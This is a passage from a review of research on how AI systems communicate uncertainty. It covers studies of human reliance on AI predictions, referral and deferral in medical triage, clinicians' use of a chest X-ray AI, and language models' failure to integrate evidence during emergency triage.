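The success rates show how information that seems to explain when to doubt a model can mislead. The paper defines them as recall, the share of people in each income group whom the model identifies correctly, but interprets them as the share of the model's predictions that are right. The two can differ greatly. If the model correctly identifies 91 of 100 low earners and 50 of 100 high earners, about 65% of its low-earner predictions and 85% of its high-earner predictions are right.

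| Model's prediction | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low earner | 91 | 50 | 65% |
| High earner | 50 | 9 | 85% |

The model is better at recognising low earners, but its predictions of high earnings are more reliable. When participants who saw these rates were unsure and the model was confident, they switched to its "low" predictions 89% of the time and to its "high" ones 41% of the time. With the confidence score alone, the figures were 60% and 57%. People evidently used the extra information, but it may have led them to doubt the wrong predictions.

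Zukerman and Maruf (2024), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models*, showed 86 people predictions of heart disease risk. Whether people accepted a prediction depended mainly on the AI's stated confidence. They preferred explanations that included this confidence, especially with a count such as "180 out of 200 residents like you". The researchers chose the numbers themselves instead of computing them from the model's performance, so the study shows which messages people find convincing and complete, but not whether those messages help them reject wrong predictions.

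### Better decisions that felt less smooth

Messages that improve decisions can be the ones people like least. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a puzzle in which a human helper describes pieces and an AI picks them from a set of 24, many of which look alike. The helper knows the target pattern but can't see which piece the AI has placed. They showed 210 people recorded exchanges and asked whether, as the helper, they would proceed or step in. About 36% of the AI's choices were correct.

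| What people saw | Accepted correct choices | Accepted wrong choices | Gap, in points | Smoothness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 | 4.08 |
| Message with a description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 | 3.38 |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong choices | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 | 3.29 |
| Description, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 9.9 | 3.33 |
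| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.7 | 3.00 |

With the original message, which often just repeated the helper's words, people could not tell right choices from wrong ones at all, yet they rated these exchanges the smoothest. They gave the lowest smoothness ratings in the two conditions where they best told right choices from wrong ones. A developer who chose between the messages by users' ratings would therefore pick the one with which people accepted 78% of the wrong pieces. Some of the difference in ratings is probably justified, because people who notice a mistake have good reason to think the exchange is going badly.

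The description of the piece gave no reason for doubt, but it helped because people could compare it with the instruction, much as participants in the fact-checking experiment could compare a verdict with the documents. Adding hedges to the description reduced acceptance of wrong choices by another 21 points. However, the researchers used the correct answers to place the hedges, adding them to about half of the wrong choices and none of the right ones, which no real system could do.

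A version that a real system could use did much worse. When the researchers placed the same hedges wherever the AI's own uncertainty was high, the hedges fell on 29 wrong choices and 13 correct ones. So 69% of the hedged choices were wrong, compared with about 64% of all choices. A message about doubt is of little use when the score behind it tracks errors this weakly. People's acceptance of the 13 correct choices fell from 87% to 49%. Their acceptance of wrong choices without a hedge rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, perhaps because they took the missing hedge as a sign of confidence. These last comparisons are only descriptive, and the overall difference from the description alone was not statistically significant.

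The score tracked errors from some causes better than others. In separate tests, Poelitz and colleagues made the instructions vaguer, down to "Place the next piece". The error rate rose from 0% to 77%, and the entropy of the AI's stated beliefs about which piece the helper meant rose from about 1.9 to 4.0 bits. When they instead added similar pieces to the set, errors rose from 19% to 50% but the entropy hardly changed. The AI often moved its best guess to one of the similar pieces and was almost as confident as before. A system that explained its doubt only when entropy was high could therefore warn the helper about a vague instruction, but it would often give no warning when it had confused two similar pieces.

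None of the messages gave a reason such as "two pieces match your description", which the helper could have answered with a distinguishing detail. The AI models rarely gave such reasons unprompted. When they worked from images, between 3.5% (GPT-4.1) and 16.7% (GPT-5) of their turns included a request for clarification, and almost all of these requests named the piece causing the confusion. GPT-5's requests were about twice as common on turns where the original AI had chosen the wrong piece (22% compared with 11%), so they carried some information about where mistakes were likely. The experiment did not test how people would have responded to these requests.

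## Evidence from medical triage and diagnosis

Researchers have studied uncertainty in medical AI in three ways. In simulations, they calculate how accurate a system would be if it referred its most uncertain cases to specialists. In expert studies, clinicians judge the system's predictions and explanations on selected cases. In clinic studies, researchers examine how staff use such a system with real patients. The most impressive figures come from simulations, in which no specialist reviews a case.

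### Referring uncertain skin lesions

*Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions* (Mahin and Li, 2026) describes a system trained to recommend whether a skin lesion needs a biopsy, using a magnified photograph, the patient's age and sex, and the lesion's position on the body. The system was right on 92.4% of 10,010 lesions. When the researchers set aside the 20% with the most uncertain recommendations, as if referring them to a specialist, accuracy on the rest rose to 98.2%.

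The 98.2% accuracy covers only the lesions the system keeps, so it isn't the accuracy of a clinic that uses the system. Out of every 100 lesions, the system gets 92.4 right, made up of 78.6 of the 80 it keeps and 13.8 of the 20 it refers. It is therefore right on about 69% of the referred lesions, and referral improves accuracy only if specialists do better than that on the same lesions.

| Specialists' accuracy on referred lesions | Total accuracy, 10% referred | Total accuracy, 20% referred |
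|---|---|---|
| 60% | 91.6% | 90.6% |
| 80% | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| 95% | 95.1% | 97.6% |
| 100% | 95.6% | 98.6% |

The clinic would reach 98.2% accuracy overall only if the dermatologists were also right on 98.2% of the lesions that were hardest for the AI. Mahin and Li did not measure the dermatologists' accuracy. Dermatologists can examine the patient and may well beat 69%, but their accuracy on ordinary lesions wouldn't show by how much. In the Serengeti experiment, people were far less accurate on the deferred photographs than volunteers had been on the whole collection.

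The uncertainty score itself worked well, since the referred fifth contained about 81% of the system's errors. But accuracy counts all errors equally, whether the system missed a lesion that needed a biopsy (149 of 1,954) or recommended an unnecessary biopsy (612). About 144 errors would remain among the lesions it did not refer, and their harm would depend on how many were missed cancers.

The system could also distinguish two reasons for doubt, though its referral rule doesn't use the distinction. The network gives each answer an evidence value of zero or more. With two possible answers, the uncertainty score is 2 divided by the sum of the total evidence and 2. The probability of an answer is its own evidence plus 1, divided by the same sum.

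| Evidence for a biopsy | Evidence against | Probability that a biopsy is needed | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.0 |

A lesion that looks equally like a melanoma and a harmless mole might have the values in the second row, and an unreadable photograph might have those in the third. A clinic could retake the unreadable photograph and send the ambiguous lesion to a dermatologist. The system instead refers any case whose uncertainty score exceeds a threshold, so it would send the unreadable photograph to the dermatologist and might not refer the ambiguous lesion. Training discourages evidence for the wrong answer, so evenly balanced evidence may be rare.

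### Deferring fewer patients

A clinic also has to consider how many cases its specialists can take. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, reduced the number of cases referred to specialists by adding uncertainty to a learning-to-defer system. They trained 50 networks on the same diagnostic task. A small additional network used the 50 probabilities and two measures of their entropy to either diagnose the patient or defer.

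In detecting fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, the method deferred 36% of patients and reached an F1 score of 0.96 on the rest. An earlier learning-to-defer method, which had no uncertainty information, deferred 69% to reach the same score. For every 1,000 patients, the new method would spare doctors 330 readings. On the three other tasks, it lowered the deferral rate by 5 to 24 percentage points.

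Two methods with equal F1 scores can differ greatly in safety. Both methods scored 0.84 for collapsed lungs, but among the patients each one kept, the new method found 85% of the collapsed lungs and the older one only 42%. A method that finds only 42% of positive cases can't have an ordinary F1 score above 0.59, so either F1 was calculated differently or one of the figures is wrong.

Liu and colleagues also tried deferring patients whenever the 50 networks disagreed about the diagnosis. On the X-rays, the networks agreed on every patient's diagnosis, including the wrong ones, so this rule deferred no one and there was no disagreement to explain. The additional network did better because it could learn from the pattern of the 50 probabilities.

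The paper's overall scores assume that every deferred patient receives the correct diagnosis. Under this assumption, deferring more patients can never do harm, and the penalty for deferral is constant. Liu and colleagues attribute this assumption to the shortage of public data with diagnoses from several experts, which a system needs to learn which patients the experts find difficult.

### When the camera changes

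A referral rule that works on one set of images may fail on another. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) developed a classifier for four kinds of skin lesion using images from dermatoscopes (magnifying instruments for examining skin). They set its referral thresholds on the same kind of image, then applied it unchanged to 1,376 smartphone photographs.

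| | Dermatoscope images | Smartphone photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all cases | 82.3% | 66.0% |
| Share of cases the system kept | 32.4% | 11.5% |
| Accuracy on the cases it kept | 97.9% | 93.0% |

The rule responded to the change by keeping far fewer cases, but the error rate on those cases still rose from about 2% to 7%. The specialists' workload would also rise, from 676 to 885 of every 1,000 patients. Loosening the threshold enough to keep 34% of the photographs would raise the error rate to about 13%.

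The two sets of images differed in their mix of diagnoses as well as in the camera used. Basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, made up about 5% of the dermatoscope images and 61% of the photographs. When the researchers gave all four kinds of lesion equal weight in both sets, the average F1 score fell by 15 points instead of 19, so the different mix explains only part of the decline.

The system was also poor at recognising when a lesion was of a kind it had never learned. In a separate test, three uncertainty scores assigned higher uncertainty to an unfamiliar lesion than to a familiar one 50% to 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. A clinic that relied on these scores would often receive a confident answer for an unfamiliar lesion, chosen from four wrong diagnoses.

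### Tracing doubt to a patient's measurements

Specialists might handle referred cases better if they knew what had caused the doubt. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* presents a method called egRUE for this purpose. The method has four steps:

1. Train a network to make the diagnosis. Its early layers compress the patient's data into a short list of numbers.
2. Train a second network to rebuild the original data from that list. The difference between a feature's real and rebuilt values is its reconstruction error.
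3. Use an ordinary prediction explanation to measure how important each feature was to the diagnosis, and scale these weights so that they sum to 1.
4. Multiply each feature's error by its weight. The result is the feature's share, and the shares add up to the uncertainty score.

As a formula,

uncertainty = Σ wⱼ |xⱼ − x̂ⱼ|

where xⱼ is the real value of feature j, x̂ⱼ the rebuilt value and wⱼ the weight. The reasoning is that the second network rebuilds patients well only if they resemble those in the training data, and that an unusual value matters more if the diagnosis depends on it.

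The main example is a 71-year-old man who smokes and drinks. The model wrongly predicts that he has lung cancer, with an uncertainty of 0.916.

| Feature | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Smoker: yes | 0.48 |
| Sex: male | 0.24 |
| Alcohol: yes | 0.11 |
| Age: 71 | 0.07 |
| All others | 0.02 |

An oncologist who saw this explanation said that the doctor must know how much the man smokes, not just whether he does. The explanation prompted a sensible question that a score of 0.916 alone would not have prompted.

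However, the oncologist supplied the reason, because the explanation contains only a number for smoking. That number could be large because the model relied heavily on smoking, because the second network rebuilt the value badly, or both. An error of 0.8 multiplied by a weight of 0.6 gives the same 0.48 as an error of 0.6 multiplied by a weight of 0.8. The second network may also have rebuilt the value badly because the man is otherwise unlike the smokers in the training data, rather than because his record lacks a detail.

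The model also has no input for the number of cigarettes. If the man says that he smokes two a day, the doctor can revise her opinion, but the model's prediction and uncertainty will not change. Developers would have to collect cigarette counts for many patients and retrain the model before it could use his answer. In this example, the explanation is therefore more useful to a doctor than to a system that chooses its own questions.

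egRUE did well as an uncertainty score on four medical data sets. For lung cancer, it ranked a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct prediction 83.5% of the time, compared with 81.4% for entropy, a difference much smaller than the variation between training runs. For colorectal cancer, the two scores were equal on this measure, and entropy correlated better with the size of the error. egRUE took about 0.002 seconds per patient, a fifth of the time a deep ensemble took.

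The largest advantage was on unfamiliar images. egRUE gave retinal scans of diseases missing from the training data a higher score than familiar scans 97.7% of the time. Entropy did so only 38.6% of the time, so it was usually lower for those diseases. But the unfamiliar scans came from a different collection, and the figure for egRUE was still 96.1% on scans of familiar diseases from that collection. egRUE was probably responding mostly to how the images had been made, so a doctor who took a high score as a sign of a rare disease would often be wrong.

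The researchers also prove that the model's error always lies between two fixed multiples of its uncertainty score. If the multiples were close together, a low score would guarantee a small error, but the proof doesn't show that they are. It also assumes that every layer of the network is linear and reversible, which is not true of most networks that compress their input. In the researchers' user study, some wrong predictions had low uncertainty.

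### Five experts and nine blood cells

In that study, five medical experts each answered nine questions about images of blood cells. Three of the AI's predictions were correct with low uncertainty, three were wrong with high uncertainty, and three were wrong with low uncertainty. For each image, the experts saw the prediction and its uncertainty score and said how much they agreed with the prediction. They then saw a map of the regions that had contributed to the uncertainty and said whether the map had raised, lowered or not changed their confidence in the prediction.

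Before seeing the explanations, the experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses (40%). The researchers conclude that uncertainty scores alone do not prevent over-reliance. However, the uncertainty score was low for the three confident errors, so it gave the experts little reason to doubt those predictions. The experts also never judged the images without the AI, so they might have made some of the 12 mistakes anyway.

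After the explanations, the experts' confidence tended to rise for correct predictions and fall for wrong ones with high uncertainty. The effect was mixed for the model's confident errors, and in four of those 15 responses the expert became more confident in the wrong prediction. Each time, the expert said, in effect, that the explanation matched their own sources of doubt about the image.

Explaining why an AI is uncertain can mislead an expert. Suppose an expert is unsure about the shape of a cell's nucleus, and the AI then highlights the nucleus as a source of its uncertainty. This agreement may make the AI seem competent, and the expert may then trust its classification. But identifying what makes an image difficult is not evidence that the AI classified it correctly.

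The study had no correct predictions with high uncertainty, which makes its favourable results hard to interpret. The explanations might simply have reinforced the uncertainty score, making people more confident when it was low and less confident when it was high. That would raise confidence in the correct predictions and lower it in the uncertain errors, as the study found. It would also lower confidence in uncertain but correct predictions, a harm the study could not have detected. The mixed result on confident errors is also roughly what one would expect if the explanations sometimes reinforced a misleadingly low score.

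The study also had no control group. The explanation always came second, so some of the changes in confidence could have come from looking at the cell for longer. The question may also have encouraged the experts to report an effect. They reported a change in confidence instead of making a new diagnosis, so it is unknown whether any of them would have changed their answer.

The sample is also too small to estimate how common over-reliance is. Even if all 30 responses were independent, 12 of 30 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 25% to 58%. The responses came from five people judging the same six images, so they provide less information than 30 independent responses would. The study does show that experts sometimes accept wrong predictions while looking at an uncertainty score, and that an explanation can raise their confidence in an error. It can't show that explanations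 improve diagnoses, or that their benefits outweigh this harm.

### Showing uncertainty to hospital planners

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) compared how people used forecasts with and without a display of uncertainty. They built a tool that forecasts how many nurses a ward will need over the next 30 days and how many will be absent. Sixteen hospital staff used it, 12 of whom were ward managers or their assistants. Each person tried the forecasts as plain lines and as lines with a shaded band that was wider where the forecast was less certain. Some started with the plain lines and others with the band. Everyone then used a version that also compared last month's forecasts with what had happened.

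| | Plain forecast | With uncertainty band | With band and past performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in own decisions (1 to 7) | 5.00 | 3.94 | 4.44 |
| Finding days that need action (F1) | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Finding days when forecasts of absence are least certain (F1) | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |

The band made people less confident, but they found the days that needed a change of plan about as well as before. Confidence was not significantly related to performance. Many people misread the band, although an information button explained that a wider area meant a less certain forecast. Showing past performance seemed to help with one question about uncertainty, but scores on another fell from 0.38 to 0.28. The version that showed it always came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

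It is impossible to say whether the loss of confidence was a good thing, because Rollwagen and colleagues drew the bands by hand to suit the questions, and the widths didn't reflect how wrong the forecasts were likely to be. With accurate bands, lower confidence might have led planners to arrange extra cover on days when the forecast was uncertain. The study does show that experienced professionals can react to a display of uncertainty without understanding it, which is a problem for the premise that people understand explanations of uncertainty.

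The tool also recommended changes to the shift plan, with or without a short reason such as "reduction of overstaffing". People accepted an average of 4.50 of six recommendations with reasons and 4.44 without. The reasons were prediction explanations, and they hardly affected decisions, but they did change where people looked. The typical share of viewing time spent on the shift plan fell from 71% to 64%, while the share spent on the recommendations rose. A manager would have to look at the plan to notice that a recommendation was wrong.

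### Escalation in a chest X-ray clinic

In a clinic, the decision to escalate often depends more on the doctor's confidence than on the AI's. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* (Kuang, Fong and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 20 doctors at a public clinic in Singapore that had introduced AI for chest X-rays. If the AI labels an X-ray normal, the doctor can act on it at once and a radiologist reports on it by the next day. If the AI labels it abnormal, it goes to a radiologist the same day. Doctors can override either default by asking for an early report on a "normal" X-ray or treating a patient before the report on an "abnormal" one.

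Doctors who were comfortable reading X-rays themselves found the AI most useful, because they could use it to confirm their reading and send patients home sooner. Those who were less sure waited for the radiologist, which was probably safer. The AI therefore helped them least, even though they might seem to need more help.

Doctors also hesitated to act on "abnormal" results because they felt the AI raised too many false alarms. The clinic had lowered the AI's threshold so that it would miss fewer problems. In an earlier validation, this threshold caught 93.2% of abnormal X-rays but also flagged about 28% of normal ones. During ten weeks in 2025, the AI labelled 410 of 587 X-rays abnormal, so only three in ten patients could take the faster route by default.

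The AI showed a heat map of suspected abnormalities, which doctors liked when it marked a single area. When it marked many, one doctor said, "the whole heat map lights up then I'm scratching my head". Another complained that the AI would still highlight a patient's pneumonia when it was improving, because it could not compare the X-ray with an earlier one. Doctors also missed being able to discuss a case, as they would with a radiologist.

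These complaints suggest that a useful explanation of uncertainty might give a specific reason, such as "This shadow could be an old infection, and there is no earlier X-ray to compare." A doctor who read that would know to look for an earlier film, and a heat map cannot express it. But the clinic's system gave no reasons for uncertainty, so the interviews don't show how doctors would respond to them.

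The doctors accepted the AI largely because a radiologist still checked every X-ray. They saw this check as a safeguard for patients and a way to share legal responsibility, and one said it would be unfair to leave that responsibility to the family doctor alone. Even with a better explanation of why the AI is unsure, a doctor may still want someone else to share the decision.

The interviews took place early in the programme, and some of the researchers worked at the same clinic, which may have made the doctors less critical. The study explains why doctors escalated but does not establish whether they escalated the right patients. Kuang and colleagues also did not measure whether patients were safer or received treatment sooner.

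### Language models that can wait for more information

In an emergency department, a nurse can often resolve doubt by asking another question. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models make good use of that option. The models rated patients' urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5. In one test, six models read 425 completed hospital records. In another, they read conversations between a nurse and a patient in stages, with five decision points. At the first four, they could commit to a rating or wait for more of the conversation, and at the fifth they had to commit.

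The scores below measure agreement with the correct rating, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A rating that is far off lowers the score more than one that is nearly right. The second column covers 50 conversations that three emergency clinicians also rated under the same rules.

| | Completed records | Conversations, free to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.215 |
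| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.638 | 0.195 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.629 | 0.295 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.612 | 0.009 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.604 | 0.016 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.280 |
| Clinicians | – | 0.887 to 0.943 |

The clinicians usually waited until late in the conversation to commit to a rating, while most models committed in the first half. Language models had generated the conversations from hospital records, but the clinicians' scores show that the conversations contained enough information for an accurate rating.

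Waiting longer would not have been enough to fix the problem. When the models had to give a rating at every stage, their agreement with the correct rating hardly improved after the first four turns, in which the patient describes the main complaint. Deleting those turns made the ratings worse at every later stage, while deleting turns from the middle of the conversation made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason at length before answering didn't help most of them either.

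The models had taken in the later information. When asked, they could reconstruct the main complaint from the rest of the conversation, and the two models tested on warning signs found more of them in urgent cases. Yet in the four models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the probability of the correct rating typically fell by a factor of two to six between the first stage and the last. Newer models may do better, but any policy of asking or waiting for more information helps only if the system can combine that information with what it already has. A model that correctly explains what is missing may still fail to use the answer.

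A model can also deal with missing information by giving a different answer for each possible value. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) tested how small open models advised patients in 60 written cases. The correct answer was one of four levels of care, from staying at home to going to the emergency department. When Gemma 3 12B could answer in its own words, it sometimes gave advice that depended on a fact missing from the case. In one example, it advised going to the emergency department if the patient's blood pressure was above 180/120, visiting a clinic the same day if the upper figure was between 140 and 180, and otherwise seeing a doctor within two weeks.

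This answer explains the uncertainty and tells the patient how to resolve it without a further exchange, but a test with four options cannot record that. In the main scoring, two other language models had to assign every answer to one of the four levels. The researchers then rescored the answers with a fifth option for those that depended on missing information. Such answers mostly did not explain the accuracy gap between formats, where Gemma 3 12B scored 81.7% with multiple choice and 71.7% in its own words. Most of the cases behind that gap involved neighbouring levels of care.

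Conditional advice also assumes that the patient can supply the missing fact. Someone without a blood pressure monitor can't follow the example, and the safest advice may then be to have their blood pressure measured at a clinic that day. For *Influences on trust in the use of AI-based triage*, Steerling, Svedberg and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 healthcare workers and 12 patients in Sweden who had used a system that questions patients by chat before a consultation. Both groups said patients do not always know what information a clinician needs. One worker thought a stomach ache was easier to describe than mental distress, and another said some patients skip questions that seem irrelevant. Briefly explaining the reason for each question might persuade such patients to answer, though the interviews did not test this.
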